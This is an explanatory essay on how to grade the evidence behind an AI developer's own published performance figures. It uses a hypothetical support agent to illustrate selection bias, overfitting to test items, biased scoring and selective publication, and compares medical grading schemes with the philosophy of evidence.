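# Grading the evidence when a team evaluates its own AI system

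## Self-published performance figures and evidence grades

A self-published performance figure is a measurement that a company or research team makes of its own product and publishes itself. Suppose a company tests its own customer-support agent, an AI program that answers customers' requests for help (tickets) without a human, and reports that the agent resolved 78% of 430 test tickets. Intercom, a real vendor of customer-service software, reports an average resolution rate of 67% for its agent Fin across more than 7,000 client teams.

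People who rely on a company's own performance figures have to decide how much weight to give them. One method is evidence grading, which medicine has developed furthest. A grader rates each claim on a fixed scale, such as high to very low, according to how well the evidence supports it. A low grade is easy to defend when the publisher may be lying, but harder to defend in the ordinary case, where everyone accepts that the company is reporting what it measured and doesn't intend to mislead.

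### What the 78% leaves open

A reader can work out the sampling error from the two published numbers. The agent resolved about 335 of the 430 tickets, so if those tickets were a random draw from all the tickets it will ever face, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from roughly 74% to 82%. But the reader does not know who chose the tickets, and so cannot assume the draw was random. The engineers may have sampled last month's queue, picked the types of request they designed the agent to handle, or thrown out tickets that were garbled or in the wrong language. A sensible team could make any of these choices, and each would produce a different percentage.

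Vendors also use different rules for deciding which tickets count as resolved. Intercom charges its clients $0.99 per resolution and counts one when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for anything more. A customer who gives up in frustration and closes the window therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Zendesk, another seller of customer-service software, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and also requires an AI check that the bot's reply was relevant. Phoning each customer a week later to ask whether the refund had arrived would give a different number again.

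It is also unclear whether the company tested one version once, or tested twenty versions on the same 430 tickets and published the best result.

Finally, the figure describes a past test, but the reader may want to know how the agent will perform next month. By then the company may have changed its refund policy, or its supplier may have replaced the agent's language model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors renewed access, so even a figure confirmed by an outsider can describe a system that is no longer in use. All of these gaps can arise without anyone lying or being careless.

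### What a grade measures

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the standard scale for medical guidelines. The GRADE Working Group began work in 2000, and by its own count more than 120 organisations now endorse or use the scale. The group's *What is GRADE?* defines a rating as the certainty that the true effect lies above or below a threshold, or within a range. The usual levels are high, moderate, low and very low.

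On that definition, a grade applies to a claim, not a number. "The agent resolved 78% of these 430 tickets by our rule" is a claim about one past test, and a grader who trusts the company could rate it high. "The agent resolves more than half of the tickets that customers send" is a claim about untested tickets, but it might earn a moderate grade because it would hold even if the 78% were well off. "The agent resolves between 75% and 80% of the tickets that customers send" is much harder to support with the same evidence.

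A grade also differs from a margin of error. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) warn in the *GRADE Handbook* that "confidence in estimates" does not mean the statistical confidence interval, although graders consider how wide that interval is. Graders also consider, among other things, risk of bias, which is the chance that the way researchers ran a study pushed its result in one direction, whatever anyone intended. The support agent's interval of 74% to 82% covers only random sampling error.

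Graders keep the grade apart from the size of the result because high-quality evidence can show a small benefit, and a careless study can report a large one. In the handbook's example, several randomised trials compared chemotherapy plus radiotherapy with radiotherapy alone in patients with inoperable lung cancer. They provided high-quality evidence that adding chemotherapy prolongs life, but only by a few months, and chemotherapy has harms, so a guideline panel might recommend the combination only weakly. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cochrane, the network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, therefore has its reviewers report certainty and effect size separately in their summary tables.

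*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well an AI agent implements each of 40 capabilities, many of them safeguards, on a scale from 0 to 3, and separately records the type of evidence, from documentation alone to independent testing. The overall score multiplies each rating, as a fraction of 3, by a credit for the evidence. A strong safeguard described only in documentation therefore scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that the assessor can see in the code, at 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. For that reason, the paper also reports ratings and evidence as separate profiles. The credits are the team's own judgement, and nobody has calibrated them.

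Even GRADE does not fully separate the size of an effect from the grade of the evidence. A very large effect can raise the grade, on the reasoning that bias is unlikely to account for all of it. If the company's previous system had resolved 5% of the same tickets, a grader would have some reason to believe the improvement was real, whoever ran the test.

### First, second and third parties

Product testing already has terms for who does the measuring. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), an international standard, covers any activity that demonstrates that a product, service or claim meets stated requirements. The activity is first-party when the organisation that provides the thing carries it out. Its designers, owners, investors and advertisers also count as first parties. A second party is a person or organisation with a user's interest in the thing, such as a buyer or prospective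 buyer. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

The support company's own test is therefore first-party. A retailer that tries the agent on its own tickets before signing a contract is a second party. So is a regulator acting to protect consumers, because it represents users' interests. A testing laboratory that neither supplies nor uses the agent is a third party. These labels fit a bare performance figure well enough, although such a figure usually comes without a stated requirement for the agent to meet.

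Under the ISO/IEC standard, a test is still first-party if the company hires a consultant to run it but controls the work. AI papers often use "second-party" differently, for evaluators the developer contracts, and some of those evaluators would be first parties under the standard.

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and define impartiality separately as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory can be free of a company's control and still want its repeat business. For grading, independent verification requires both, so the checker must not have built the system or stand to gain from the result.

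### Honest, transparent, re-runnable, checked

These four words mean different things, though people often use them as rough synonyms when they praise a published figure. A report is honest if the company states what it measured and does not intend to mislead, so the support company can be entirely honest while publishing only "78% of 430".

Transparency depends on whether the company publishes the tickets, the settings, the rule for "resolved" and the number of versions it tried. Publishing these lets others examine the method, but it does not make the method sound. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored AI evaluation reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave, and they state that they did not assess whether the evaluations were methodologically sound. A company could earn a 3 by fully describing a test that was much too easy.

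Others can re-run the test only if they have the same materials and the same version of the agent. Even if the support company describes its method completely, it may be unable to provide these, because the tickets contain customers' names and addresses or because it has already switched off the version it tested. Naik and colleagues give more credit to a published test suite that anyone can re-run than to runs that the developer submits. Both are first-party evidence, but outsiders can check the integrity of a published suite by running it instead of taking the developer's word.

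A report counts as checked only once someone has done the checking. If the company posts a complete test suite and nobody downloads it, the evidence for the 78% is unchanged, except that an error would now be easier to find. The four properties also need not be met in order, since an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can check a figure that the public cannot examine.

ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which can confirm claims about results already obtained, from validation, which concerns whether a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An outsider who re-scored the 430 tickets and counted 335 successes would have verified the 78%, but would not have shown that the agent will do as well for next month's customers.

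### Why the figures come from builders

Developers seem to publish most of the performance figures that people quote about AI systems. This is a judgement based on how companies release systems, not a count. Developers often release a new model with a model card or system card that reports their own results, and Reuel and colleagues observe that policymakers and users rely on those results instead of running their own assessments.

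The most obvious reason is access. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), acknowledges that an organisation assessing its own AI system benefits from its access to the relevant material. NTIA also judged internal evaluations to be more mature at the time than independent ones, though the comments it cites came from trade associations and a software company, which had an interest in saying so. With the support agent, the company holds the tickets and the logs of every version it ran, while an outsider can do little more than chat with the agent as a customer would.

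Builders also have a motive to measure performance. A company needs a resolution rate to improve and sell its agent, and Intercom also needs one to bill for it. This motive affects what companies measure. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

Where that motive is weak, outsiders do much of the measuring. Reuel and colleagues looked at reporting on bias, privacy, environmental effects and four other social impacts. The 186 reports that developers issued with their models averaged 0.77 out of 3 for detail, against 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Some of that gap arises because the team searched for third-party studies topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, which favored detailed outside work. Still, developers had published little or nothing on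 several of these subjects, and outsiders could not fill every gap, because only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from or what the model cost to build.

Being closest to the system also has drawbacks. NTIA notes that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outside evaluators would. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, a design for a common system for reporting flaws in AI products, that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their own systems, particularly when people use those systems in settings the developers never planned for. The support company's engineers know what the agent is meant to do, and may write the test around that.

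### The question in two parts

The source of a figure matters to its grade because reports seldom disclose how the company chose the tickets, what rule it used for "resolved" and how many versions it tried. If a report does disclose all three, a grader could reasonably ignore the source. Otherwise, the source is a proxy for what the reader cannot see, since the company made each of these choices with an interest in how the number came out. How good a proxy it is depends on how far builders' figures differ from independent ones, which researchers can measure.

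If a grader lowers a figure to the bottom grade because the company published it itself, the grader is making a strong claim about the figure, though not accusing the company of lying. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's national health research council (NHMRC), reproduces GRADE's wording for that level, which is that the grader has very little confidence in the estimate and the true effect is probably substantially different from it. For the agent, this would mean that its real resolution rate is probably far from 78%. A grader who knows only that nobody outside the company has checked the figure needs some further reason to say that.

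## How an honest builder's figure can still be wrong

A grader can mark down a company's figure without accusing anyone of lying, because honest measurement can go wrong in at least six ways. A team may report the best of several versions, tune the system on the test cases, choose test cases like those it built the system for, define and judge success itself, stop testing when the figure looks good, or leave weak results unpublished.

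### Reporting the best of several versions

Suppose the support company built ten versions of its agent, ran each one on the same 430 tickets, and released the version that scored highest, at 78%. That is a sensible way to choose a version, but publishing the score used to choose it is a problem.

Each version's score is its true resolution rate plus some luck, because its wording may happen to suit these particular tickets, and a language model can answer the same ticket differently on another run. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck, and for a rate of 78% on 430 tickets it is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 430), or about 2.0 points. If the ten versions are equally good, only luck separates their scores, and the company has published the score of the luckiest one. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean,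 according to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics. With a standard error of 2.0 points, the top score would exceed the true rate by an average of 3.1 points, so the published version would on average have a true rate of about 75%.

This happens even though each of the ten scores is unbiased. A lucky result raises the highest score, but an unlucky one hardly lowers it because another version takes the top place. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in decision analysis, and other fields call it the winner's curse.

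The expected excess of 3.1 points assumes that the versions' errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because all ten versions faced the same tickets. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the error into a part that all the versions share and a part specific to each version. If the 430 tickets happened to be easy, all ten scores would rise together, so only the specific part of the error affects which version the company picks. If the errors correlate at 0.5, half of the variance is shared and the other half has a standard deviation of 2.0 × √0.5, or 1.4 points. The expected excess is then 1.54 × 1.4, or about 2.2 points. The shared half still makes the figure uncertain, but it is as likely to push it down as up.

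| Equally good versions | Expected excess in standard errors | In points, independent errors | In points, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The excess grows quickly over the first few versions the company tries and then slowly, so going from one version to ten matters much more than going from ten to sixteen.

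Selection bias is largest when the versions are equally good. If one version is better than the rest, it will often win on merit, and less of its winning score is luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that real differences between the candidates can only reduce the bias. In Smith and Winkler's simulation of three options, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 standard errors too high when the options are equal, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard error apart, and 0.21 when they lie two apart. For the support agent, three versions with true rates 2 points apart would produce an excess of about 1.1 points, against 1.7 if they were equal. The simulation figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Their original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant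 at another firm pointed out.

The company could remove the excess by scoring the winning version again on tickets that played no part in the choice. An ordinary margin of error around the winning score would not remove it, because that margin is calculated as if the version had been picked in advance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares common reporting habits, including this kind of interval, with methods that account for the selection.

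### Tuning on the test cases

Engineers usually change the instructions, run the tickets, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat, rather than writing ten versions and testing them all at once. Each round selects between two versions using the same 430 tickets, so luck accumulates in the score.

Hu and Tang measured how much reusing the same test items inflates a score, using language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small, reused set of items. They then compared the final score on that set with accuracy on 600 unused items. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries by intent, and solving school maths problems. With 16 reused items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the unused items. With 256, the gap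 was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries, loops with 16 items raised their score on those items by 12.5 points, but accuracy on the unused items fell slightly, by an amount within the margin of error.

In this study, the models saw examples of failures from a separate pool, so the whole gap came from deciding what to keep. The support company's engineers would probably go further by reading the tickets the agent failed and adding a rule for each one, which should widen the gap.

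The same thing happens with tools that improve prompts automatically. Hu and Tang ran one such tool, GEPA, on instructions it had already improved once. When GEPA used 16 items to choose between candidates, its score on those items rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, while real accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't undermine their published gains, but it does affect anyone who takes the score the tool displays as the result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), on AI-written clinical notes, describes a smaller case. Tuning on 20 consultations gave an apparent improvement of five to seven points, which disappeared on 47 held-out consultations.

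It is hard to say how much this would add to the 78%. The company has 430 tickets, closer to 256 than to 16, so a few points seems more likely than twenty. But Hu and Tang tested instructions for fairly simple tasks, using small models, and did not examine agents. Machine learning researchers have long known about the general problem. Cawley and Talbot (2010) warned about it in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, when most of the field was tuning much simpler models.

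The usual remedy, testing on held-out data, gives a less precise score, which may be why honest teams skip it. If the company sets 100 tickets aside and never tunes on them, the score on those tickets is unbiased, but its standard error is about 4 points instead of 2. Hu and Tang found the same trade-off when they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias in the loop's reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by nearly 6 points.

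### Choosing the cases and judging them

Suppose the company designed the agent for order tracking and refunds, which make up four-fifths of customers' tickets. The agent resolves 78% of those tickets but only 40% of the rest. If the 430 test tickets are all about orders and refunds, the company reports 78%, while the rate over the whole queue is 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 40, or about 70%. Testing ten times as many order and refund tickets would only confirm the 78%.

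Cleaning the data can have the same effect. If the company started with 460 tickets and threw out 30 garbled ones, all of which the agent would have failed, then the agent resolved 335 of 460, or 73%.

The company also decides what counts as success, and the vendors described earlier differ on that. Even with a fixed rule, somebody has to apply it. Suppose the company's scorer accepts every ticket the agent resolved, but also 10% of the ones it didn't. A reported rate of 78% then corresponds to a true rate of about 76%. If the scorer accepts 20% of the failures, the true rate is 72.5%. The mistakes in this example all go one way because a scorer who knows what the agent was trying to do will tend to read an unclear reply generously. An automated judge may make its own kind of mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* is about judges that check what a clinical note contains and miss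 what it leaves out. An automated judge of support replies could similarly pass a polite, accurate answer that doesn't mention the form the customer must fill in to get the refund.

Medical statisticians have names for these errors. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes population bias, where the people studied differ from the people a decision concerns; outcome bias, where the study measured something other than the outcome of interest; and detection bias, where assessment of the results differs systematically between the groups compared. One cause of detection bias is failing to blind the assessors to who received the treatment. The support agent's test has no comparison group, but a scorer who wants the agent to do well can introduce a similar bias.

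### Stopping early and leaving results out

A company can also get too high a figure by checking the running total while it tests and stopping once the total is high enough. Suppose the agent's true rate is 75% and the company would be happy to publish 78%. If it commits to 430 tickets and looks once at the end, the chance of getting 78% or more is about 8%. If it instead looks after 215 tickets, publishes if the rate is at least 78%, and otherwise runs the other 215 and looks again, the chance rises to about 18%, on the usual normal approximation. More looks would raise it further. The company can do this without altering any result, and stopping once the answer seems clear saves money.

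Leaving out weak results can also make an accurate figure misleading. If the agent resolves 78%, 70%, 66% and 62% of tickets for four clients, the company may write a case study about the first. The 78% is accurate for that client, but the average across the four is 69%. AI developers have also tested several private variants of a model before publishing a score for one.

Published figures can be too high even when no single company leaves anything out on purpose. Suppose ten companies have equally good agents, and each tests one version once on its own 430 tickets. Only the company with the best result issues a press release. The published figure is then about 3.1 points too high on average, the same as if one company had picked the best of ten versions, and full disclosure by that company would not reveal the error. Medicine has a long record of this problem. *Sources of dissemination bias*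 (2010), published by EASE, an association of science editors, summarises work by Bowden, Jackson and Thompson, who note that studies with significant results or larger effects are more likely to be published.

### Adding an error term

A simple model brings these mechanisms together:

y = θ + b + ε

Here y is the reported figure and θ is the true value. For the support agent, θ is the share of all customers' tickets that it would resolve. The systematic error, b, comes from the way the company ran the test, and the sampling error, ε, comes from which tickets happened to be in it. This is a simplified version of the model that Turner and colleagues use to combine medical studies of different quality. They point out that publishing an interval that covers only random error is misleading when there is reason to suspect bias.

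Nobody outside the company knows b, but a reader can describe it with a mean and a standard deviation. The mean might be 2 points, because the choices above mostly push the figure up, and the standard deviation might be 4, because the size of their effect is so unclear. These values could come from separate sources. If the choice of tickets contributes a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and the judging contributes a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.4, the means add to 2 and the squared standard deviations add to 16, which gives a standard deviation of 4.

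The best estimate of the true rate is 78 − 2 = 76%. Independent uncertainties combine by their squares, so the estimate's standard deviation is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either way, from roughly 67% to 85%. The interval that counted only sampling error ran from 74% to 82%.

Testing more tickets barely helps. Quadrupling the tickets to 1,720 halves the sampling error to 1.0 point, so an interval based on sampling error alone would shrink from plus or minus 4 to plus or minus 2. But the full uncertainty only falls from √20 to √17, which narrows the interval from plus or minus 9 to plus or minus 8. Even with unlimited tickets it would be nearly plus or minus 8, because b doesn't depend on how many tickets the company runs through the same test.

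On these assumptions, the company's 430 tickets give about as much information as 86 tickets drawn at random from the whole queue and scored without bias. The 1,720 tickets are equivalent to about 101 such tickets, and no number of tickets gathered and scored the company's way could match more than about 107.

More tickets do reduce the errors that come from exploiting luck. With 1,720 tickets, the expected excess from reporting the best of ten falls from 3.1 points to 1.5, and Hu and Tang's gaps shrank in the same way as their test sets grew. That excess is part of ε, because the company has picked a version with a lucky ε, so it adds to b. If the company both picked the best of ten and made the other choices above, a reader would subtract both corrections, leaving about 73%.

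The bias can also go the other way. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, there is about a 31% chance that b is below zero and the company has understated its agent's performance, for example by testing it on unusually hard tickets. Turner and colleagues found something like this when they applied their method to eight studies of anti-D, an injection for pregnant women whose blood group is Rhesus negative. Adjusting for bias made the estimated benefit about 10% larger, but the main effect was to make the combined estimate less certain, as its variance almost tripled.

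### A grade as the expected size of the error

When everyone agrees that the company is honest, the grade can be read as a judgment of how large b is likely to be compared with the claim the figure has to support, which is close to GRADE's own definition. With the illustrative values for b, the agent almost certainly resolves more than half of its tickets. There is about a 91% chance that it resolves more than 70%, but only about a 40% chance that its true rate is between 75% and 80%.

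On this reading, the builder's honesty counts for only a little. It rules out that the company made up the number, but the figure could still be wrong because of the choice of tickets, the scorer or the unpublished results.

The weak point is the source of the values for b. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*, compare evidence from earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) with expert opinion about the particular trial. For a builder's figure, the first kind of evidence would be studies that measure how far builders' results differ from independent ones, which exist in medicine, education and criminology. Turner and colleagues note that this kind of evidence mostly gives the average bias, not how much the bias varies between studies. For the support agent the variation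 matters more, because the mean of 2 only shifts the estimate, while the standard deviation of 4 more than doubles the width of the interval.

This penalizes a careful company for the carelessness of others as long as the reader can't tell them apart. If the company showed that it drew the tickets at random and had them scored by people who didn't know which system had answered, a reader might reasonably set the mean of b to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The interval would then be 78, plus or minus about 4, almost the same as from sampling error alone.

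### A grade as a record of how hard the claim was tested

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim would very probably have failed the test, or passed it less well, if it were false. She calls the second property severity. It measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

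The claim that the agent's true rate is above 75% has passed a fairly severe test if the company tested one version once, on a random draw of tickets, and it scored 78%. If the true rate were only 75%, a score at least that high would have occurred about 8% of the time. If the company instead tested ten versions with independent errors, and each had a true rate of 75%, the best of them would have reached 78% more than half the time. A best score of 78% is therefore close to what the company should have expected even if the claim were false.

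Mayo uses "biasing selection effects" for cases where the way someone chose the data or the hypothesis violates the severity condition, seriously alters it, or makes it impossible to assess. Her blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) describes researchers who look for a drug's benefit in one subgroup after another, then change how they measure the benefit, and so are likely to report one even if the drug does nothing. A support company would be doing the same if it tried several rules for "resolved" and kept the one that gave the best figure. Severity is impossible to assess for most published figures. If the company doesn't say how many versions it tried, a reader can't tell whether the test was the 8% kind or the more-than-half kind. On Mayo's account, that silence alone is a reason to lower the grade, for a university as much as for a company.

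Mayo also says in a footnote that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough, and that the method must be one that would have found them if they existed. This directly answers a company that defends its figure by saying its engineers really tried to break the agent. They may well have, but the 430 tickets may still have been ones the agent was bound to do well on.

Some statisticians, including van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, reject this way of thinking. They prefer Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On their view, the strength of the evidence depends only on the data and the hypotheses, so it doesn't matter whether the researchers would have stopped earlier if the results had looked good. It follows that 335 successes in 430 tickets support a given success rate for the winning version equally well whether the company tried one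 version or ten. Mayo (2022) replies to them in a set of slides that the complaint about cherry-picking and convenient stopping is that the test has failed to rule out a misleading result in the case at hand, not that the method goes wrong too often in the long run.

In practice the two sides may be closer than this suggests, at least when the reader knows about the ten versions. Hu and Tang's correction is Bayesian. It pulls the winner's score towards the average of all the versions, and all the way to that average if the versions are equally good. A Bayesian who sees all ten scores would therefore discount the 78% too, for a different reason. If the company reports only the winner, neither approach can make the correction properly.

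A grade based on severity can also differ from one based on the expected size of b. Suppose the company shows its agent resolving 20 tickets picked for a sales demonstration and concludes that it resolves more than half of all tickets. A reader who knows that Intercom reports an average of 67% for its agent might think the claim is probably true. But the demonstration would have gone well whether or not the claim was true, so the claim has passed no real test. Its severity grade would be very low, though a grade based on its likely truth could be fairly high. Mayo accepts this gap, saying in a summary of a 2019 talk that well-tested claims and highly probable claims are different goals, and that this is why experts so often disagree about statistical reform.

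### A grade as trust in the speaker

Most people would ask whether they can trust the company. Philosophers have studied this question under the heading of testimony, meaning what we learn from being told. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is both sincere and competent about it, in the sense that if she sincerely said it, it would be true.

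Fricker treats sincerity and competence differently. She thinks a listener may assume that a speaker is sincere unless there are signs of lying, but should stay alert for those signs. A listener may assume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, the listener needs a specific reason to think this speaker is competent. She also observes that honest mistakes are harder to spot than lies, because liars often give themselves away and a person who is sincerely wrong has nothing to hide.

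On this view, a company's good faith shows that it is sincere, but not that it is competent to make a particular claim. It is probably competent to say that 335 of 430 tickets met its rule, because that only requires counting its own records. But the claim "Our agent resolves 78% of customers' tickets" also depends on whether the test tickets resemble the rest and whether "resolved" matches what customers would say, and honest teams often get those things wrong. A low grade for that claim therefore doesn't imply that the company is lying.

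Builders' knowledge of their own system is a good reason to give their word more weight on some questions. They know which language model the agent uses, which settings it needs and how it usually fails. An outsider who sets up the agent badly could report 60% for a system that really does better, and the builders would be the first to notice. Their word is also the best evidence available for statements such as "this version ran with access to the order database".

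But competence in Fricker's sense applies to a particular statement, and knowing the agent well doesn't tell the engineers how typical the 430 tickets are. It also doesn't protect them from the winner's curse, since a lucky score looks the same to them as a good one. The company's closeness to its system therefore supports its claims about customers much less than its claims about the system.

Other philosophers set a lower bar than Fricker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes non-reductionists, who think we have a right to believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it. In a standard example, a traveller asks a stranger for directions to a hotel and seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. A non-reductionist could say that readers are justified in believing the 78% in the same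 way. But readers can have reason to doubt the figure without doubting the company's character, for example if there is evidence that self-published figures usually run high.

Fricker's idea of competence is close to Mayo's idea of severity. A competent speaker wouldn't sincerely say the rate is above 75% unless it was. A severe test would probably not have given such a good result if the rate were 75% or less. Both depend on what the company would have published if its agent were worse than it thinks, and a reader can judge that only from how the company ran the test.

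Of the three readings, the expected size of the error is the best basis for a grade, because readers use grades to decide whether to rely on a claim, and so need to know how far off it may be. Severity is the better guide when nobody has measured how far off similar figures tend to be, because a reader doesn't need a value for b to ask how easily the test could have produced 78%. The philosophy of testimony is most useful for explaining to the company why its undisputed honesty doesn't determine the grade.

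## How grading schemes treat results from a system's own builder

Readers seldom have the information to work out how far off a builder's figure might be. Grading schemes have dealt with this in three ways. In some, graders judge only how a team designed and ran its study, so a careful study earns the same grade whether or not the builder ran it. Some reserve the highest levels for results that an independent party has produced or checked. Others record who produced a result in a separate field beside the grade.

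Most medical scales grade evidence by study design and conduct. Registries of social programmes, security certification schemes and AgentStripes, a scale for AI agents, include the evaluator's independence in their levels. R-BED, a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, records independence separately.

### Judging design and conduct

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Graders then lower the rating for any of five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question), imprecision and publication bias. They can also raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if larger doses produce larger effects, or if the studies' known flaws would have hidden an effect instead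 of creating one. Neither list includes who ran or paid for the studies, so a drug company's randomised trials start with the same high rating as a university's.

GRADE treats sponsorship as a reason to suspect publication bias. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, writing for the GRADE Working Group in the BMJ in 2008, gave the example of flavonoids, a group of plant compounds, as a treatment for haemorrhoids. Fourteen trials had shown large apparent benefits, but they had enrolled only 1,432 patients in total, and sponsors were heavily involved in most of them. Other small trials may have found no benefit and stayed unpublished. A grader who suspects this lowers the rating for the whole body of evidence, even without finding fault with any of the fourteen trials.

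The same reasoning would apply to a support company that tested its agent for four clients and published only the best result, but a grader would have little evidence that results were missing. A common check for publication bias is a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its size and may show a gap where small, unfavourable studies should be. A single result is not enough to draw one, so the grader would have to lower the rating on suspicion or leave it unchanged.

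PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to the support agent's case. Reviewers use it to judge studies of prediction models, such as a model that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack, and a model's developers usually publish the first figures on how well it works. Reviewers assess how well the developers built the model separately from the risk of bias in the performance figures. Both assessments cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. None covers who built the model or who paid for it.

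The original PROBAST, from 2019, dealt with the builder indirectly, through the data used for testing. If developers had tested a model only on the data they built it from, PROBAST advised reviewers to rate the risk of bias as high even when all four areas looked fine. It made an exception for very large datasets if the developers had also done some internal check, such as cross-validation. Developers could avoid the high rating by testing the model on separate data themselves. Under a rule like this, the support company would get a worse rating if it had tuned its agent on the 430 tickets than if it had tested it on tickets from a client it had never worked with, even if its own engineers ran both tests.

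Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, also sort evidence about AI systems without considering who did the testing. The first of their two properties, internal validity, is whether the system's behaviour comes from its intended design and not from something else, such as a quirk in the data. The second, external validity, is whether the behaviour holds up with other data, users and settings. A builder could in principle supply good evidence of either.

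A builder graded this way can improve its grade by running a better test, which seems fair to an honest company. But the grader has to know how the builder ran the test. If a report gives only "78% of 430", the grader must either guess how the test was run or use the source as a clue, and medical researchers have argued about whether using the source this way is legitimate.

### Whether funding is a source of bias

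In 2008 Cochrane adopted a risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials that covered six sources of bias, such as poor randomisation and patients dropping out, plus an optional "other". Reviewers rated each as low, unclear or high risk. Funding wasn't one of the six. The 2008 edition of Cochrane's handbook suggested that reviewers could count sponsorship as a possible bias. By the 2011 edition, funding was optional information for the table that describes each trial.

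At a Cochrane symposium in Quebec City in September 2013, Lisa Bero, who studies industry's influence on research, argued that funding should be a standard item in Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician, argued against it. Both published their arguments as editorials later that year.

Bero argued that funding fits the definition of bias, that researchers had found evidence of bias linked to it, and that the tool could not detect this bias. She thought her opponents were assuming that reviewers can identify every way bias arises, measure it perfectly and correct for it when they pool results. This objection is the strongest part of her case. A sponsor could influence a trial through many small decisions, such as the dose of the rival drug or the day patients report their pain, and a published report may not explain any of them. Reviewers can usually find out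 who funded the trial, so they could use funding as a proxy for the decisions they can't see.

Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem and that Cochrane handled them badly. But he didn't think a trial's funding made its result wrong. Highly skilled professionals tend to run industry trials, following detailed and well-documented procedures, and he saw little evidence that these trials have worse methods or more fraud. He argued that the trouble lies mainly in which outcomes a company reports, which studies it publishes and which rival treatment it chooses as the comparison.

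His main example was rofecoxib, the painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck sponsored the VIGOR trial, which compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds but five times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). The trial's paper described the difference in heart attacks as consistent with the theory that naproxen protects the heart. Of the 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

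Sterne argued that the VIGOR trial had correctly shown the harm, and that "the results were staring the scientific community in the face". If reviewers had marked the trial as high risk of bias because Merck paid for it, they would have given that evidence less weight.

The comparison drug also mattered. Sterne cited a 2006 meta-analysis that found drugs of rofecoxib's type moderately increase the risk of vascular events such as heart attacks. High doses of ibuprofen and diclofenac did so too, but high doses of naproxen did not. A trial of rofecoxib against high-dose diclofenac might therefore have shown no extra risk, even with faultless methods. Sterne proposed comparing all the candidate drugs in a network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many pairs of treatments.

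He argued similarly about the flu drug Tamiflu. He saw little sense in rating the published trials as high risk, because the bias was in the meta-analysis, which had almost certainly left out the negative trials. He considered commercial sponsorship a reason to search harder for missing results and to look closely at the comparison drug, but not in itself a reason to dismiss the evidence.

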